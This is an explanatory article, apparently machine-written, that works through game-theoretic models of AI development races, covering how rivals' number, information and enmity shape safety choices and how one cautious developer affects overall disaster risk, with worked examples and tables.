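# What AI race models imply about the effect of one developer's safety preferences

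## What is an AI race model, and where does one developer's caution enter it?

An AI race model is a small mathematical game in which developers, either companies or teams, compete to build a powerful AI system first. Each developer decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the modeller works out what they will all choose when each knows the others face the same decision. Researchers have written such models since 2013, mostly to find out which factors make a race more dangerous, such as the number of competitors or the size of the prize.

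The models also bear on a current dispute over whether to slow AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. If that reasoning holds, a developer that cares more than its rivals about avoiding a disaster can achieve little by acting on its concern. Whether it holds depends on the details of the game, which require a few tools from game theory to follow.

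### A race between two developers

A game has players, a set of options for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of options. Payoffs need not be money; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives winning and feeling guilty as examples.

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. Each can be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one wins 80 percent of the time. A careful winner causes a disaster 10 percent of the time, and a fast winner 40 percent. The loser gets nothing, and a disaster leaves the winner with nothing too. The numbers are arbitrary, but they let us calculate each developer's expected payoff for every combination of choices.

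| A's choice | B's choice | A's chance of winning | Chance of disaster | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 50% | 10% | 45 | 45 |
| careful | fast | 20% | 34% | 18 | 48 |
| fast | careful | 80% | 34% | 48 | 18 |
| fast | fast | 50% | 40% | 30 | 30 |

The 48, for instance, is an 80 percent chance of winning times a 60 percent chance of no disaster times the prize.

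A player's best response is the option that gives it the highest payoff given what the others do. If B is careful, A gets 45 by being careful and 48 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 18 by being careful and 30 by going fast. A's best response is therefore to go fast either way, and since the game is symmetric, so is B's. Both go fast, which is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. If both were careful, both would be better off and the risk of disaster would be a quarter as large, but neither can bring that about alone. This game is a prisoner's dilemma. AI development may or may not have the same structure.

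### Safety costs speed

Care loses races in the example because the example, like the rest of this literature, assumes that effort spent on safety is effort not spent on winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives each team a score equal to its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a lab must divide its computing power among serving customers, training stronger models and doing safety research.

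In another family of models, the race runs in rounds, and each team chooses SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), safe play costs more and is slower. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round is worth 4 in total. A safe move costs 1 and advances the player one step, while an unsafe move costs nothing and advances the player one and a half steps. If two players split the 4 in proportion to speed, an unsafe player earns 2.4 against a safe one, who is left with 0.6. Two safe players earn 1.0 each, and two unsafe players earn 2.0 each. The race lasts nine rounds on average. After nine rounds, a player who was always unsafe has advanced 13.5 steps and one who was always safe has advanced nine, with a final prize of 100 still to be awarded.

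In practice, safety can slow a developer down because it involves testing, data curation, research on social impact, and a willingness to delay a release or abandon a project, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They also acknowledge that being first may not bring a large advantage. A company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and sometimes does better as a result. AI development may also be a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no end point. Developers have less reason to cut corners on safety when being first is worth less.

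### Who bears the disaster

In the example, a disaster ruins both developers, whichever one caused it. Armstrong and colleagues assume the same, with a payoff of zero for every team. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and in Gan's, a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake.

Shared ruin sounds as though it should make everyone careful. It does so only in part, because a developer that speeds up endangers its rivals' stakes along with its own and weighs only the danger to its own. Gan calls this the hazard externality, "hazard" being the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. (A hazard of 1 percent a month, kept up for a year, amounts to about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.)

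In the race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), by contrast, a company's risk of disaster grows only with its own unsafe choices, and a disaster wipes out only that company's payoff. One company's caution therefore does not protect the others, and no company has reason to fear a disaster caused by a rival.

The payoffs mostly leave out people outside the race. Gan omits customers' benefits and any losses beyond the labs' own stakes. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took into account even part of the wider social loss.

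Modellers also disagree about whose system can do the damage. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, solve their model once with a risk from every developer and once with a risk only from the winner. If both developers in the example could cause a disaster, with the same 10 percent risk when careful and 40 percent when fast, the total risk would be 64 percent with both fast, 46 percent with one careful and 19 percent with both careful. A careful developer would lower the total risk even if it lost the race, and the risk would no longer depend on who won.

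### Wanting safety and choosing it

A developer's safety preference is how much it would give up, in speed or in its chance of winning, to avoid a disaster, whoever causes it. Jensen and colleagues write a payoff with a place for this. For developer $i$ it is

$$u_i = \sigma_i q_i - \Big(1-\sum_j \sigma_j q_j\Big)d_i - r\,(X_{s,i}+X_{p,i}).$$

Here $q_i$ is the developer's chance of winning, $\sigma_i$ is the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, and the prize is worth 1. The middle bracket is the total chance of disaster, and $d_i$ is developer $i$'s loss from a disaster beyond the lost prize. The last term is the cost of computing power for safety ($X_s$) and performance ($X_p$) at price $r$. Raising $d_i$ strengthens the safety preference, since the developer suffers this loss whichever developer causes the disaster.

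The two-developer example is this formula with free computing power, a prize of 100 and $d$ set to zero. Suppose A now counts a disaster as a loss of 50, while B still counts it as nothing. If B is careful, A gets 40 from care and 31 from speed, so it now prefers care. If B is fast, A gets 1 from care and 10 from speed. Speed is still B's best response to anything A does, so A goes fast too and the risk stays at 40 percent. A's preference has changed without changing its safety level, the amount of safety it ends up choosing, so someone watching only the choices could not tell A from B. A would choose care against a fast rival only if it counted a disaster as a loss of more than 200, twice the value of the prize.

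The same gap appears in more serious models. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, once there are more than a critical number of firms, they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that at least roughly matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) even though they expect its arrival to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out, so the firm may as well race and hope to win. Askell and colleagues believe competition pushes many AI companies to take more risk than they would like.

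The risk of disaster can also fall without a developer becoming more averse to it. Jensen and colleagues find that the risk falls towards zero if a single developer gets cheap enough computing power, because its rivals can no longer keep up and it can be careful without falling behind. They also separate preference from belief. A developer may dread a disaster and still spend little on preventing one because it thinks safety is easy.

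Armstrong and colleagues use enmity in their model instead of a separate cost of disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). A team with low enmity gains little by winning, so it has little reason to take risks to win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives two reasons why a firm might have low enmity. Being first may not be worth much, or a disaster may threaten the wider economy the firm depends on.

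### Three routes from one developer's preference to everyone's risk

If A's loss from a disaster rises to 250, A becomes careful whatever B does. B stays fast, and the risk falls from 40 percent to 34 percent, a small reduction for so strong a preference.

Part of the effect is direct, since when A wins, its system is safer than it would have been. If A still won half the time, this alone would lower the risk of disaster to 25 percent. But A now wins only one race in five. The other four go to a developer that causes a disaster in 40 percent of its wins, which brings the risk back up to 34 percent. A change in who wins can therefore undo much of what a safer system achieves.

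The remaining way A's caution can affect the risk is by changing what its rivals choose, and in the example so far B did not change its choice. Suppose, though, that B counts a disaster as a loss of 50. B would still not slow down against a fast A, for the same reasons that A did not slow down earlier. But against an A that is sure to be careful, B does better by being careful too (40 against 31), and the risk drops to 10 percent. A is equally cautious in both cases, but its caution changes B's choice only if B is concerned enough about a disaster.

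### Complements and substitutes

In a race, caution is a strategic complement if more caution from one developer makes the others more cautious, and a strategic substitute if it makes them less cautious. Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced these economic terms in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a 1985 article about firms that compete in several markets at once.

Two developers' safety efforts are complements when more caution by one leads the other to be more cautious. For example, developer A adds three months of testing before its next release, and developer B, no longer afraid that A will release a few weeks earlier, adds two months of its own.

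If safety efforts are substitutes, A adds the same three months of testing, but B decides that the field is now safer and cuts its own testing to secure the lead.

Developers' safety choices can be complements even when one developer's caution doesn't change what the other does. In the first version of the example, where a disaster matters to each developer only because it means losing the prize, B earns 12 more from speed than from care if A is fast, but only 3 more if A is careful. A's caution cuts B's gain from racing by three quarters, but B still races because its only alternative is full care. If B could slow down a little, it might.

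How rivals respond to one developer's caution varies between models and even within one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down when one firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, rivals slow down or speed up depending on how large the prize for winning is relative to what every lab keeps if no catastrophe happens.

### From patent races to AI races

The mathematics of AI race models dates from around 1980, when economists began to model firms racing for a new technology. Fudenberg and Koh trace this work from the models of Glenn Loury (1979), Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980), and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980), in which each firm makes a single investment decision, to models from later in the 1980s in which firms watch each other's progress, leapfrog, or become discouraged when they fall behind. These models don't include a disaster that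 research itself causes and that harms every firm, so a firm that slows down becomes less likely to win without making anyone safer.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman added the risk of disaster to race models in 2013. In their model, every team chooses its safety level once, and all teams have the same level of enmity. Only a footnote mentions different levels, as a possible refinement. *To regulate or not* (2019) added rounds, during which teams earn money from products and an unsafe team may be found out and lose its customers. *Information Hazards in AI Races* examined what rivals know about each other. In 2023, Jensen and colleagues let developers buy computing power and differ in how much they mind a disaster.

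The models of 2026 are closer to the current argument about pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at its own steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading system is ahead of that research. Gan models a race between three labs with illustrative numbers. Also in 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* turned the repeated game into an experiment, and *Humans Are More Diverse* had frontier language models play a similar game.

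## Why does safety fall when rivals multiply or draw level?

In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, every team has the same preferences. Any change in safety therefore comes from how many rivals a team has, how close they are, and what the teams know about one another.

### Capability, safety and enmity

Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$ with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c-s$, wins the race. The winner's system succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. The losers' systems do no harm.

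Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to every other team, where $e$ is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If $P_i$ is team $i$'s chance of winning, its expected payoff is

$$u_i = P_i s_i + (1-e)\sum_{j\neq i} P_j s_j.$$

The parameter $\mu$ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions raises its score by 1. That is enough for the weakest possible team to catch the strongest if $\mu=1$, but it closes only a quarter of the gap if $\mu=4$. When $\mu$ is close to zero, precautions are almost the only thing that separates the teams, and in equilibrium no team takes any.

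### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

If every team chooses the same $s$, each wins with probability $1/n$. Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning, rather than watching a rival win, is worth $s-(1-e)s = es$, so the team gains $\varepsilon es/\mu$. On the other side, its system is now more likely to fail by $\varepsilon$, which matters only if it wins, so the cut costs it $\varepsilon/n$. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

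$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or complete safety if the fraction is 1 or more.

With $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If there are five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent.

Cutting safety by a given amount raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount against four rivals as against one. But the team bears the downside of the cut only if it wins, and it wins less often against more rivals, so the expected downside of the cut is smaller.

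Armstrong and colleagues describe the fall in safety as a ratchet. With two teams and the same parameter values, if B is completely safe, A does best at a safety level of 0.82, which wins it two races out of three. B's best response to 0.82 is 0.70, A's best response to that is 0.62, and the next steps are 0.57 and 0.54. The levels settle at 0.5, where each team expects a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed completely safe.

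### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability $x$ can choose its safety based on $x$. In equilibrium, stronger teams have higher scores, so a team with capability $x$ wins if all its rivals are weaker, which happens with probability $(x/\mu)^{n-1}$.

Cutting safety now has a larger effect on the chance of winning. Strong teams spend part of their advantage on safety, so the scores lie closer together than the capabilities do, and a small cut overtakes more rivals. If $s'(x)$ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, the balance between gain and cost is

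$$e(n-1)\,s(x) = x\,\big(1-s'(x)\big),$$

and the solution is

$$s(x)=\frac{x}{en-e+1},$$

again with a ceiling of 1. With $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, a team of capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4 against one rival and 0.16 against four.

To find the overall risk, we average over the possible winners. The strongest of $n$ teams has capability $x$ with density $nx^{n-1}/\mu^n$, so as long as even the strongest possible team takes some risk,

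$$\int_0^\mu \Big(1-\frac{x}{en-e+1}\Big)\frac{nx^{n-1}}{\mu^n}\,dx = 1-\frac{n\mu}{(n+1)(en-e+1)}.$$

The numerator is $n$ times $\mu$ because the winner's average capability is $n\mu/(n+1)$. With $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, the risk is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. Both figures are higher than when teams know nothing about capabilities. Weak teams now know they are weak and choose less safety, and even the strongest possible team chooses no more safety than it would without that knowledge.

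### When everyone can see the leader's margin

If all capabilities are public, the leader only has to think about the team in second place. Call the distance between them $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team has to go just below a safety level of $s-\Delta$, and winning that way is worth about $s-\Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as $s-\Delta \le (1-e)s$, so the highest safety level the leader can afford is

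$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e},$$

or 1 if the lead is at least as large as $e$.

Suppose the enmity $e$ is 1, the leader's capability is 0.8 and the second team's is 0.5. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.3. If the second team's capability is 0.7 instead, the leader can maintain only 0.1, although nothing about the leader has changed. Its safety level falls in proportion to its lead. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader could maintain safety levels of 0.6 and 0.2 with the same leads, because the second team has less to gain from overtaking.

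The number of teams now affects risk only through the size of the lead, which averages $\mu/(n+1)$. With $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, two teams have an average lead of a third and a risk of 67 percent, while five teams have an average lead of a sixth and a risk of 83 percent. These risks are the same as when each team knew only its own capability. A new team makes the race more dangerous if it lands just behind the leader but has no effect if it comes in third.

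The table applies the three formulas to other values of $\mu$ and $e$.

| Importance of capability and enmity | Teams | Risk, capabilities unknown | Risk, each knows its own | Risk, all public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu=1$, $e=1$ | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| $\mu=1$, $e=1$ | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| $\mu=1$, $e=0.5$ | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| $\mu=1$, $e=0.5$ | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| $\mu=4$, $e=0.5$ | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
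| $\mu=4$, $e=0.5$ | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues present this as an information hazard, a case where knowing more does harm. If teams do have information, the safer arrangement depends on how much capability matters ($\mu$) and on the enmity between teams ($e$). Openness, where teams know everyone's capability, is safer when capability matters little and enmity is low, but secrecy, where each team knows only its own, is much safer when capability matters a lot. With five teams, doubling $\mu$ from 4 to 8 cuts the risk from 4.0 percent to about 0.1 percent under secrecy, but only from 27 to 14 percent under openness. This is because the winner takes risks under secrecy only if every team is weak, whereas under openness it does so whenever the top two teams have similar capability.

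### When more teams make the race safer

In the last two rows of the table, five teams that each know only their own capability are slightly safer than two. This is the one exception to the rule that extra rivals add danger. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks in this case, and that with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

That is right when $\mu$ is large, but the reason is different at $\mu=4$. With two teams, a team cuts corners if its capability is below 1.5, and both teams are below 1.5 in 14 percent of races. With five teams, competition is fiercer and the threshold rises to 3, and all five are below it in 24 percent of races. A winner that cuts corners is therefore more common with five teams. But the best of five such teams is usually close to the threshold and cuts corners only a little, so its average risk is 17 percent, compared with 33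 percent for the better of two. Multiplying the chance of such a winner by its average risk gives an overall risk of 4.0 percent with five teams and 4.7 percent with two.

The exception is narrow. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when $\mu$ is above about 3.8, and at an enmity of 1 only when it is above about 7.3. The risk is already low in that range. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think splitting them up would help only in very specific situations. Later work mostly agrees with the general rule. For example, according to Gan's summary, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a more fragmented industry shifts resources towards speed.

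### How much a small lead is worth

The highest score always wins in this model, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax that assumption for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Scores still equal capability minus safety, but a state with score $k_i$ beats one with score $k_j$ with probability

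$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}},$$

where $e$ is, for once, the mathematical constant and not enmity. The number $m$ is the race's decisiveness. At $m=0$ the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 in the score wins 55 percent of the time at $m=1$, 73 percent at $m=5$ and 98 percent at $m=20$. As $m$ grows without limit, the model turns into the one from 2013.

More decisive races are generally more dangerous. In a less decisive race, a state has little reason to give up safety for a small advantage, since it probably won't change the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the risk rises with decisiveness, $m$, both when capabilities are unknown and when each state knows only its own. For public capabilities, they prove only that the risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in one decided by a coin toss.

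Revealing capabilities also has two opposing effects in this model. If states discover that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain from cutting corners and the leader can be careful. If they discover that they are close, both cut safety sharply. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness. In an example with $\mu=1.44$ and an enmity of 0.9, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private up to a decisiveness of about 6, and riskier above it.

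A small cut in safety changes the odds of winning most when two states know they are level. If the race becomes less decisive, that cut gains them much less, and both quickly become more careful. States that can't see each other's capabilities usually aren't level, so they react more slowly. Openness doesn't add much risk in this example, though. Under the 2013 formulas, the risk is about 49 percent with or without it when the race is perfectly decisive.

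Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s as an example of a state that believes it is behind but can't see by how much. The Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force believed its rival was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly instead of giving up, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. The paper's example of a close race in which each side can see the other's progress is the space race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States revived a delayed satellite project and had its own satellite in orbit four months later.

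These examples show that the mechanism is plausible, but they are weak tests of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to fit the four combinations of large or small gap and public or private information. In the missile case, they document a fast build-up rather than a cut in safety.

The atomic bomb better illustrates the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built soon. Spending on the Manhattan Project rose to 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944, and the project tested a bomb even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But Emery-Xu and colleagues have to infer decisiveness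 from how certain people sounded, because nobody can measure it directly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should disclose capabilities early in a field's development, when effort does not reliably lead to success, and that secrecy is safer near the end of a race. Their model takes the amount of information as given, but real competitors choose what to reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that information can help in a different way if states can make agreements and respond to one another over time. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do respond to each other over time, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a safe pace.

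### If the loser's system can also cause a disaster

The results so far assume that only the winner's system is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let overall safety be a weighted average, with weight $\gamma$ on the winner's safety and $1-\gamma$ on the loser's. When capabilities are unknown, this makes both states less careful, although a state's precautions now count whether it wins or loses.

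Suppose two states with $\mu=1$ and an enmity of 1 are in a perfectly decisive race. If only the winner's safety counts, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both states' safety counts equally, each chooses 0.25, and the risk rises from 50 percent to 75 percent. A state that cuts corners still gets the full improvement in its chance of winning, but it now bears only half of the resulting loss of safety when it wins, because the other half of the danger comes from its rival's choice. In the previous section's example, a careful developer lowered the total risk more when both systems were dangerous, but everyone's choices were held fixed.

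### Can a close race be safer?

In the 2013 model, a leader's safety depends on its margin. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that whether a large lead is good depends on the team that is behind. Their model also has two states, but runs over many periods. Each state is at one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level at the end of each period. In every period it can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. A more capable version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and runs no risk.

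A state that knows more can deploy a given version more safely. With the values Stafford and colleagues use in one illustration, a state has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster if it deploys the most capable version it can build, and a 1 percent chance if it deploys a version one step below that. A state at the first level has no lower version to deploy, so it runs the 11 percent risk if it acts at all. Once it reaches the second level, it can deploy a first-level version at 1 percent risk.

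Whether a laggard takes the larger gamble depends on how much it minds losing and on how likely its basic version is to end the race. Let $e$ be the harm from losing, on a scale where a disaster is 1, and let $p$ be the chance that a basic version ends the race, by victory or disaster. If two states are level at the second stage and both wait for mastery, each loses half the time, for an average harm of $e/2$. Deploying the basic version early removes that harm with probability $p$ but causes a disaster with probability $d$, so it is worthwhile only if $pe > 2d$. If $d$ is 1 percent, both states wait whenever $pe$ is 0.02 or less.

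Above that threshold there is a range in which level states deploy cautiously but a laggard still holds back, because its own version is too dangerous. In this range, a gap is safer than a tie. Above it, the laggard gambles and a tie becomes safer. If the laggard is otherwise certain to lose, it gains from gambling when $pe$ exceeds the disaster risk of its crude version. The leader may then deploy early as well, partly to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

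The most dangerous rival is behind and desperate but still good enough to have a chance. If it falls further back it gives up, and if it catches up it has safer options. Stafford and colleagues get similar results with three states. When enmity and the effectiveness of the basic version are both high, the race is safest with all three level. When either is low, it is safest with one leader and two laggards. In between, it can be safest with two leaders and one laggard.

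This changes the 2013 model's assumptions rather than contradicting the model. When the highest score always wins and everyone can see the scores, a laggard that takes risks and still loses has no effect on the outcome. If a laggard can win by luck, or cause a catastrophe by trying, its recklessness becomes part of the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some experimental support for this, as participants who were behind showed a stronger tendency to choose UNSAFE. Fudenberg and Koh find, however, that tied firms both pause unless their capabilities are too far above what safety research can handle, in which case they race.

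Stafford and colleagues also show that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In another of their examples, where enmity is 0.3, neither state deploys its most capable version at any stage if doing so carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent. If research lowers that risk below about 17 percent, both states deploy it at every stage, and the total risk can rise. Further safety improvements then reduce the total risk. The effect depends on states having been cautious beforehand, so it is less likely when enmity is high and they are already deploying their most capable version.

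When the model has several equilibria, the paper's figures show the safest one, so real competitors could be less safe. The paper is also cautious about using its results to recommend widening or narrowing the gap between rivals, because reducing enmity may be more effective. In its model, raising enmity never lowers the risk, whoever is ahead.

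## What changes when only one developer cares more about safety?

Modelling one developer's caution requires letting enmity differ between developers, a refinement that Armstrong and colleagues left to a footnote. Later models have often kept players identical too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two players racing to AGI, leaves to future research the case where a catastrophe costs one player more than the other. The results below are this reference's own calculations from Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 payoffs, not their findings.

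### Turning a safety preference into enmity

In the 2013 model, a stronger safety preference has to enter through enmity. Suppose a developer values winning at 1 and a disaster at $-d$, and loses $h$ if a rival succeeds in its place. Adding $d$ to every payoff and dividing by $1+d$ puts these values on the 2013 scale without changing any of the developer's choices. Its enmity is then

$$e=\frac{h}{1+d}.$$

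A developer that gets nothing when a rival wins, and considers a disaster no worse than that, has $h=1$, $d=0$ and an enmity of 1. If it instead counts a disaster as an extra loss as large as the prize, then $d=1$ and its enmity is 0.5. We can therefore represent one developer's stronger safety preference by halving its enmity.

Under the formula, a safety preference can also have no effect. Suppose a developer counts a disaster as an extra loss as large as the prize, but thinks a rival's success would be just as bad. Then $h$ is 2, its enmity is back to 1, and it takes the same risks as a developer that cares only about the prize.

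### Two teams, one of them more cautious

Let two teams, A and B, race with $\mu=1$ and no information about anyone's capability. A's enmity is 0.5, B's is 1, and each knows the other's. Their expected payoffs are

$$u_A=P_A s_A+\tfrac12 P_B s_B,\qquad u_B=P_B s_B.$$

If A's safety level is higher than B's by $g$, A wins only if its capability is higher by more than $g$, which happens with probability $(1-g)^2/2$. If either team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $(1-g)\varepsilon$.

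For A, winning rather than watching B win is worth $s_A-\tfrac12 s_B$. Balancing the gain from a cut against its cost, as in the symmetric case, gives

$$(1-g)\big(s_A-\tfrac12 s_B\big)=\frac{(1-g)^2}{2},\quad\text{or}\quad s_A=\frac{1+2s_B}{3}.$$

B gets nothing if A wins, so its condition is

$$(1-g)\,s_B=1-\frac{(1-g)^2}{2}.$$

Both conditions hold when $g$ is about 0.108, where A's safety level is 0.784 and B's is 0.675. The table compares this result with those for other combinations of enmity.

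| A's enmity | B's enmity | A's safety | B's safety | A's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 40% | 28% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 33% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 0% |

A wins fewer races than before, but its chance of winning without a disaster rises from 25 to 31 percent, while B's rises from 25 to 41 percent.

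B becomes more careful although its preferences have not changed. It now wins 60 percent of the time, so it is more likely to suffer the consequences of cutting corners. It also gains a little less from each further cut, because its score is already higher than A's. Safety levels are therefore strategic complements here, meaning that when one developer chooses more safety, the other does too, and the ratchet from the 2013 model runs towards more safety. Starting from 0.5 each, A moves to 0.67, B responds with 0.60, A moves to 0.73, B to 0.64 and A to 0.76, and they eventually settle at 0.78 and 0.68.

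One developer's preference affects everyone's risk in three ways, which together lower it by about 22 points. If each team still won half the time, A's extra safety would lower the risk by 14.2 points and B's by another 8.8. But B wins more often than A and its system is less safe, which adds back 1.1 points.

This division understates how much depends on B, because B's response also stops A from falling far behind. If A chose 0.78 and B stayed at 0.5, A would win only 26 percent of races and the risk would be 43 percent. But A's best response to a rival fixed at 0.5 is 0.67, which leaves the risk at 44 percent. The result is the same if B mistakes A for an ordinary rival. In both cases, A's preference lowers the risk by 6 percentage points rather than 22.

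A can also reduce the risk only so far on its own. Once A's enmity falls to about 0.28, A is completely safe. B settles at a safety level of 0.82 and wins two races out of three, so the risk stays at 12 percent however much more A cares about avoiding a disaster. Halving both teams' enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk entirely, but reducing only A's from 1 to 0 does not, although the total reduction is the same.

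### When everyone can see who is ahead

Now suppose that capabilities are public and A leads B by $\Delta$. As in the symmetric case, the limit on A's safety is the level at which B would start to gain by overtaking. That depends on how much B minds A's success, so the enmity in the formula is B's:

$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e_B},$$

with a ceiling of 1. A's own enmity does not appear.

A's safety preference gives it no reason to choose a different level. Going below the limit would only add risk, since A would win anyway, and going above it would let B overtake. A doesn't want to be overtaken, because it can win with a safety level almost $\Delta$ higher than whatever B chooses. Letting B win would mean a less safe winner, so even a leader with an enmity of 0 prefers to win.

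In the earlier example, with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and an enmity of 1, A's safety is 0.3. Halving A's enmity doesn't change this, but halving B's raises A's safety to 0.6 and lowers the risk from 70 to 40 percent. Averaged over all possible capabilities with $\mu=1$, the risk is 67 percent if the more cautious team is the leader, the same as if neither team were cautious. If the more cautious team is the runner-up, the risk is 42 percent, the same as if both were cautious.

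A cautious runner-up lowers the risk even if it doesn't win, because it is less tempted to overtake, so the leader can be careful. A cautious leader doesn't benefit from its own caution unless its rival is cautious too.

Critics and observers of Anthropic mostly put it in the leader's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the company as currently winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock market listing on the way. CA23 (2026), writing under a pseudonym in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have little lead to use for safety, probably less than a month. The leader's preference matters least when its lead is narrow and its rival wants to win. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that Anthropic will not pace the frontier on its own and that it believes any measure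 beyond admitting outside evaluators has to apply across the industry. The model would lead us to expect this position from a leader whether or not it was cautious, so the position tells us little about Anthropic's preferences.

The result depends on A and B choosing at the same time. If A had a lead of 0.3 and could bind itself to complete safety before B chose, B would overtake with a safety level just under 0.7, and the risk would be 30 percent instead of 70. A leader with an enmity of 0.5 would accept this, since its payoff would be 0.35, compared with 0.3 from winning. A leader with an enmity of 1 would get nothing, so it would refuse. A leader's safety preference can therefore lower the risk a great deal, provided the leader can make a binding promise and is prepared to lose.

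### Adding a cautious third team

In the cases so far, the cautious developer has been one of the two teams already in the race. A company founded to make AI safer adds a competitor, which has a different effect.

If capabilities are again unknown, $\mu=1$, and two incumbents each have an enmity of 1, the risk is 50 percent. If a third team with the same enmity joins, every team's safety falls to 1/3 and the risk rises to 67 percent.

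Suppose instead that the third team, C, always takes full precautions, whatever the others do. It wins only if its capability exceeds both of the others' by more than $1-s$, where $s$ is the incumbents' safety level. The probability of that is $s^3/3$. The incumbents share the remaining races equally, and each balances a small gain in its chance of winning against the greater risk in the races it wins, so

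$$s=\frac12\left(1-\frac{s^3}{3}\right).$$

This gives a safety level of 0.481. C wins 3.7 percent of races, and the risk is 49.9 percent. C's few safe wins almost exactly offset the slightly lower safety of the incumbents, so its presence makes practically no difference.

Most companies that join a race want to win it, so we also need to consider a third team that is cautious but adjusts its safety level to the competition. The table shows the result for each kind of third team.

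| Third team | Its safety | Each incumbent's safety | Its chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.50 | – | 50.0% |
| enmity 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33% | 66.7% |
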